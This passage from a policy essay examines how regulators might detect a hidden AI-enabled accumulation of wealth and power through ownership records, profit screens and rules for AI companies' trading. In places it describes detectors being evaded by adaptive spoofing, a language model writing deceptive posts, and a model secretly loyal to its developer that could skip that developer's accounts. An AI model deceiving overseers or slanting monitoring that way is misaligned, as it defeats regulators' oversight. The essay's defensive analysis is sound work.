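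Others are investing even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, much of it on data centres and their energy supply, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. No secret trader could borrow or spend on this scale. Lenders and shareholders provide this money because they know, or think they know, what the companies are building.

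There is strong reason to doubt that someone would get rich in secret first and reveal their power later, because selling AI openly is faster and legal. Selling openly also makes most of the tools in this section irrelevant, because growth through sales involves no merger or cartel.

Growing in the open has drawbacks, though. Competitors can see which products sell and build their own versions, and several companies now have very capable models. A listed company must publish audited accounts and answer to shareholders. Voters and politicians can see its wealth and may try to limit what it does. An owner who wanted more power than voters and politicians would tolerate might therefore raise money publicly and keep only the most important things secret.

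A model for internal use is the most obvious thing to keep secret. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and gave it to about 40 organisations to strengthen their cyber defences. No regulator had required the company to restrict the model or tell anyone about it. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Safety is a good reason to hold a model back, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is the only reason.

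A company's accounts would show its revenue, its spending on computers and any very large trading profits, and its share prospectus would name its biggest shareholders. Neither document would normally show what an unreleased model could do, who could give it instructions, or whether an executive was using it to advise a supposedly unrelated investment firm.

The FTC can order companies to provide information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, asking mainly about the partnerships between AI developers and the cloud companies that had invested in them.

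## How surveillance could be redesigned for this threat

Most market investigations start from a possible offence, although the FTC can begin a study without suspecting anyone. A system meant to find someone secretly accumulating wealth and control would have to track who is gaining power, whether or not they seem to have broken a rule. It would add up each beneficial owner's holdings across all the main markets, then rank owners by persistent profit as well as by suspicious conduct. Most of the data exist, but different organisations hold them and several laws keep them apart.

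### Joining accounts to owners

American brokers know who owns most of their corporate clients, and the CAT groups accounts that share a tax number. The IRS has a further link, because a company that applies for an employer identification number must name a "responsible party", normally a person who controls it, and give that person's tax number. If the woman with ten companies in the earlier example filled in the forms honestly, the IRS has her number on all ten applications. But the law that keeps tax returns secret also protects these forms, so the SEC can't search them. Congress would have to add an exception, as it has for agencies that collect child support.

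The federal register of company owners can no longer help investigators much. The Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners, in a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Corporate Transparency Act remains law, so a later administration could write a new rule, but it would have to collect the information again.

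Software that linked accounts would also make mistakes. In 2012, about 285,000 companies had the same registered address in Wilmington, Delaware, because they used the same agent there. A program that treated a shared address as proof of shared ownership would have wrongly assigned them all to one owner. Requiring another match, such as a common bank account, would prevent most of these errors but would miss some real links.

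European regulators are ahead because their trade reports name the client and they kept access to ownership registers, but records of an owner's trades may be spread across many national authorities. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to give the EU's securities regulator oversight of major markets, according to Euronews' *EU countries agree to shift major financial market oversight to ESMA* (2026). This could make cross-border searches easier. EU data-protection law would still require a specific legal purpose for combining the records. Market abuse law provides that purpose when regulators are looking for market abuse, but probably not when they are looking for people who are merely becoming very powerful.

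### Combining the markets

An owner who expects AI companies to prosper might hold a swap on one company's shares and another on a whole share index. The first goes into the SEC's reporting system and the second into the CFTC's. A-Team Insight traces this split to the Dodd-Frank Act, which divided derivatives between the two agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. Reporting to the CFTC began in late 2012, and the SEC's system started almost a decade later.

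The agencies are now trying to bring their data together. In March 2026 they signed an agreement under which they plan to share direct access to both kinds of swap data and coordinate purchases of blockchain data and analytical tools, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). They will also coordinate surveillance across markets, according to an SEC fact sheet (2026). But the agreement is not legally binding (Arnold & Porter's *Singing the Same Tune*, 2026), so future leaders could let it lapse. In June the agencies asked for comments on aligning their two reporting systems (Orrick's *SEC, CFTC seek public input on harmonizing swap and security-based swap data*, 2026).

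Analysts would also need one identifier for each owner. For customers without a legal entity identifier, futures brokers and swap dealers could convert tax numbers into codes using the same process the CAT uses, so regulators could match the codes without collecting names.

Covering currencies and crypto would take more work. Congress would probably have to require banks and trading platforms to report spot currency trades (those for immediate delivery). American crypto exchanges already have to report their customers' sales made since the start of 2025 to the IRS, but tax secrecy applies to these reports too.

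### Ranking owners by profit

Once the accounts are joined, the basic calculation is simple:

profit = money from sales − money spent on purchases + value of what remains

Suppose an owner buys a million shares at $50, sells 600,000 at $60, and still has 400,000 when the price is $58. The sales brought in $36 million and the remaining shares are worth $23.2 million, so after subtracting the $50 million purchase price, the profit is $9.2 million. The regulator would repeat this for every position, subtract what an owner taking that much risk would normally have earned, and apply the test for luck described earlier. Since someone who doubles $10,000 poses no threat, it would rank owners by their excess profit in dollars rather than by their percentage return.

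A ranking based only on the CAT could be badly wrong. The CAT records trades but not holdings, so it lacks the cost of shares bought before the record began. It also leaves out futures and swaps. On the main day in SEBI's case against Jane Street, a ranking that excluded options would have put the firm among the losers.

The law is also unclear. Rule 613 lets regulators use CAT data only for surveillance and regulatory purposes. A list of accounts that repeatedly buy before takeovers clearly qualifies. The SEC would find it harder to defend a list of the country's most successful investors, and the rule that replaces Rule 613 would need to settle whether the second list is allowed.

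### A hundred innocent owners

Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 owners, one of whom is carrying out a hidden power grab. The screen has an 80% chance of flagging that owner (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 100 innocent owners. A flagged owner therefore has about a 1 in 126 chance of being the real case. If nobody is attempting a power grab, the screen will still flag about 100 owners.

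The 0.1% false-positive rate is optimistic. One of Bollen and Pool's flags picked out 23% of hedge funds with no known problems. At that rate, the screen would flag about 23,000 innocent owners.

A stricter threshold would remove nearly all the lucky owners but not the skilled ones. The screen would flag the Medallion fund, for example, every time the regulator ran it. Most of the remaining false positives would be the world's best lawful traders, and further statistical tests of their returns wouldn't clear them.

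A second-stage review would therefore have to look beyond returns. Reviewers could check who supplied the money, who can give the traders instructions, what information the trading models received, and whether the owner has undisclosed stakes in other companies. Lies about ownership would be the most useful thing to look for, because successful traders don't need to tell them. Lying to a bank or in a federal filing is also often a crime, which would give reviewers grounds to investigate further.

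If the reviewers refer 90% of real cases and 5% of innocent owners for a full investigation, they would refer about five innocent owners and have a 72% chance of referring the real one. Each referred owner would have about a one-in-eight chance of being the real case. That might justify a subpoena, but it is far from proof.

If each review took one person six months, the 101 reviews would take about 50 person-years, equal to a year's work by nearly a tenth of the CFTC's staff as of April 2026. At $250,000 per person-year, they would cost an affordable $12.6 million or so, about 8% of the CAT's 2026 budget. With 23,000 flagged owners, the reviews would take 11,500 person-years, so the design depends on keeping the false-positive rate very low. Later rounds would be cheaper because reviewers who already understood a firm could look only at what had changed.

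Authorities in some other fields already use two stages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators routinely screen bids and prices for signs of collusion. It also describes a general pattern in which suspicious results lead to a deeper forensic review. But those regulators are looking for an offence. The SEC can examine registered brokers and advisers without suspicion, but a company trading only its own money may be neither. To review such a company's lawful profits, the SEC would probably need a new power like the FTC's.

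### Detectors and manipulators that adapt

Any screen for misconduct may become less useful as people learn how it works. Wang and Wellman modelled this problem for spoofing in a simulated market in *Market Manipulation* (2020). They trained a detector to distinguish a spoofer's orders from those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell. They then trained another program to make the spoofer's orders look more like the market maker's while trying to preserve their effect on the price. After each round, they retrained the detector on the altered orders.

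| Version of the spoofer | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on price, compared with the original | Average profit in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 100% | 411 |
| First adaptation | 0.59% | 100% | 50% | 362 |
| Second adaptation | 0% | 100% | 30% | 310 |
| Third adaptation | 0% | 100% | 22% | 303 |

The detector was almost useless when out of date but caught everything once updated. Disguising the spoofing also reduced the spoofer's profit. A trader who bought and sold in the same way without spoofing earned 324, so after two adaptations the spoofer had nothing to gain by spoofing. A regulator that keeps its detectors current could therefore make manipulation unprofitable, even if manipulators keep finding new ways to evade detection.

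The detector in the simulation had thousands of correctly labelled examples of each new disguise, an advantage regulators rarely have. Wang and Wellman suggest generating possible disguises in advance and training the detector on them, which would help if manipulators came up with similar ones. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge.

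*Hide-and-Shill* (2025) applies a similar idea to crypto markets, where manipulators often use misleading messages. Its detector trained against a language model that kept changing its deceptive posts. The detector achieved an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would mean it found every case and raised no false alerts. The same language model wrote 20,000 of the test cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would do against a different opponent. F1 scores also depend on how common manipulation is in the test, and manipulation would be much rarer among 100,000 real owners.

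Adaptation would affect a profit screen differently, because lawful trading contains no deceptive orders for a detector to learn to recognize. An actor that limited its profits to avoid attention would also gain power more slowly, so the screen might still have some value as a deterrent.

### What regulators are building

Regulators have announced more AI than they have put to use. When the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, praised AI before Congress in April 2026, the agency's inventory listed just three uses of it, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. Some of what he described was Microsoft's office software. The agency has requested an extra $11 million for its data division in fiscal 2027.

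The CFTC seems to have some working tools. Selig told the news site CoinDesk that in-house systems for reviewing swap data and supporting surveillance already helped staff draw conclusions about certain trades, according to Traders Union. The same interview covered plans to use AI to review registration applications and monitor trading (PYMNTS's *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance*). In October he still described AI for policing markets as something the agency was building, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

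Blockworks' *CFTC to adopt Nasdaq surveillance to monitor crypto markets* reports that the CFTC also chose Nasdaq's SMARTS system, which dozens of exchanges and regulators already use, to watch crypto derivatives and prediction markets.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority works with about a billion rows of data a day. Its chief executive said in June that the regulator was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets (Rathi's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026)). A draft of his October speech proposed that agents could also review cases and point out gaps in the intelligence, but gave no timetable and left judgments about AI-driven manipulation to human specialists (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026)).

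On December 4, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. The article covers ESMA and the National Futures Association (NFA), the American futures industry's self-regulatory body, among others. ESMA's executive director had discussed her ambitions for AI and the obstacles to it at a conference in Paris (Paperjam, *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*). The NFA signed an agreement in May to share information with the SEC (SEC, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026).

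Of these projects, exposure monitoring is the closest to what a search for hidden accumulation would need, because it starts with the size of a position. Most of the others would help regulators find familiar kinds of abuse faster. None of the announcements includes a plan to rank beneficial owners by lawful profit across all markets.

### Rules for AI companies' trading

Watching the few companies capable of building a superhuman trader may be easier than looking for the trader among 100,000 owners. If there were ten such companies, a regulator could examine all of them every year without a screen. This would miss an actor who had stolen a model or built one unnoticed, but it would cover the executives and secretly deployed models that appear most often in the scenarios.

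Staff at American investment advisers who have access to information about clients' trades must report their own trades every quarter and get permission before buying into initial public offerings. AI companies' staff face such rules only if their employers impose them. A similar law could cover everyone who can use an unreleased model or knows what it can do. It should also apply to trades on prediction markets, where OpenAI and Google have already had trouble.

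The company's own trading is a harder problem. One option is to require AI developers to tell the SEC about any trading they do, including through funds that their executives control, and to keep logs of what they tell their trading models. A stricter option is a ban. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, has generally stopped American banks from trading for their own short-term profit since 2015. It needed exceptions for hedging and for serving customers, and regulators have struggled to tell permitted trades from forbidden ones. An AI company would need exceptions too, since it has to invest its cash and hedge against changes in exchange rates.

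Selig has indicated that the CFTC may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The agency has been meeting firms that want to put AI models into trading advice software and exchanges. Rules for those products might not cover a developer that used a model privately.

Any such duty should fall on the company. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can slightly change a model and redeploy it under a new name, which would weaken rules or penalties tied to a particular model.

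### What California's SB 53 requires

California already requires AI companies to disclose some information about the risks of using their models internally. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

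The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what matters for detecting an economic power grab. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's control, or a model committing crimes like theft without meaningful human oversight. A model that stole $2 billion by itself would probably qualify, but a company wouldn't have to disclose that its model had lawfully earned its owners $100 billion.

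Legislators could close this gap by adding a few questions to the quarterly summary, such as whether the company or its executives used an unreleased model to trade or to advise an investment firm. A false answer would be an offence even if the trading was lawful.

### Computing providers and whistleblowers

Cloud companies' billing records could help to check those answers. If a firm with 20 employees and no product rented 50,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay about $876 million a year, which might reasonably prompt questions. But the bill would not show what the chips were doing, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider. In Stix and colleagues' scenario, better algorithms replace extra hardware, so billing records would also show little.

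American law generally prevents cloud companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, which needs a subpoena or other legal order to get them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their largest training runs and owners of very large computing clusters to report them, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but this would not cover an American company renting chips in the United States.

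An employee may know more than any of these records show. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. SEC rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations, and in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke these rules. But an engineer who discovered that a model was secretly but lawfully making billions would have no violation or covered danger to report, and could be sued for revealing a trade secret. A new law could protect employees who confidentially report concealed trading or ownership to a regulator, even if they could not point to a crime.

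A firm with few human staff may have no engineer for whistleblower rules to protect. Idowu and colleagues suggest adding AI agents to report collusion among the others. This could work on an exchange or another platform that someone independent controls. It offers little protection against an owner who controls all the agents and can switch off the ones that report.

### The case against building it

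A system that combined everyone's trading records in shares, derivatives, currencies and crypto would reveal more about people than any financial database the American government now runs. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to privacy in their banks' records. But in 2018 it ruled that police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's location, because it reveals so much about a person's life. Opponents could plausibly argue that a complete trading history is more like the phone record than the bank records.

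Screening owners by code instead of by name would reduce the intrusion. With the numbers above, the regulator would ask for about 101 names and leave 99.9% of owners anonymous, and it could be required to get a judge's permission for each name. The codes would not protect privacy completely, since someone who knew a few of a person's trades might recognise the rest.

Skilled traders would also object to having to explain their methods to officials because they were successful, and a strategy can lose its value if competitors learn of it. Some might trade less or move abroad. Penalizing only concealment and other offences would partly address this, but the review would still burden only successful traders. That limit on penalties would also leave the government unable to act against an honest owner whose AI was lawfully outcompeting everyone else.

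The cost is hard to predict. The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected, and the new system would cover many more markets. But a few hundred million dollars a year is small compared with the sums in the scenario. Taxpayers and investors would be paying to prevent something that may never happen, though the system would also help catch ordinary fraud.

The objection about power is more serious. Insiders might misuse the CAT, and the danger would be greater with this system because its staff would know every large investor's positions and could protect a friend by closing a review. A combined record of positions would also be worth far more to thieves than the SEC's database of company filings, which hackers broke into in 2016. Traders used unpublished earnings reports from that database to make at least $4.1 million.

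Putting fewer people in charge makes this worse. Lothian (2026), in *The CFTM’s One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*, argues that the CFTC's shift towards a single leader raises the risk of lobbying influence, and calls for restoring a full bipartisan commission. The same reasoning supports dividing control of the surveillance system between agencies, recording every search, and having an independent inspector read the records. Each safeguard would slow the search, which matters if the actor needs only a year or two to succeed.

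Regulators would also have to decide whose AI to use. The best models come from the companies regulators would be watching, and a model secretly loyal to its developer could overlook that developer's accounts. A regulator could test its screen on invented cases it had not shown the supplier, and compare the results with those from a competitor's model.
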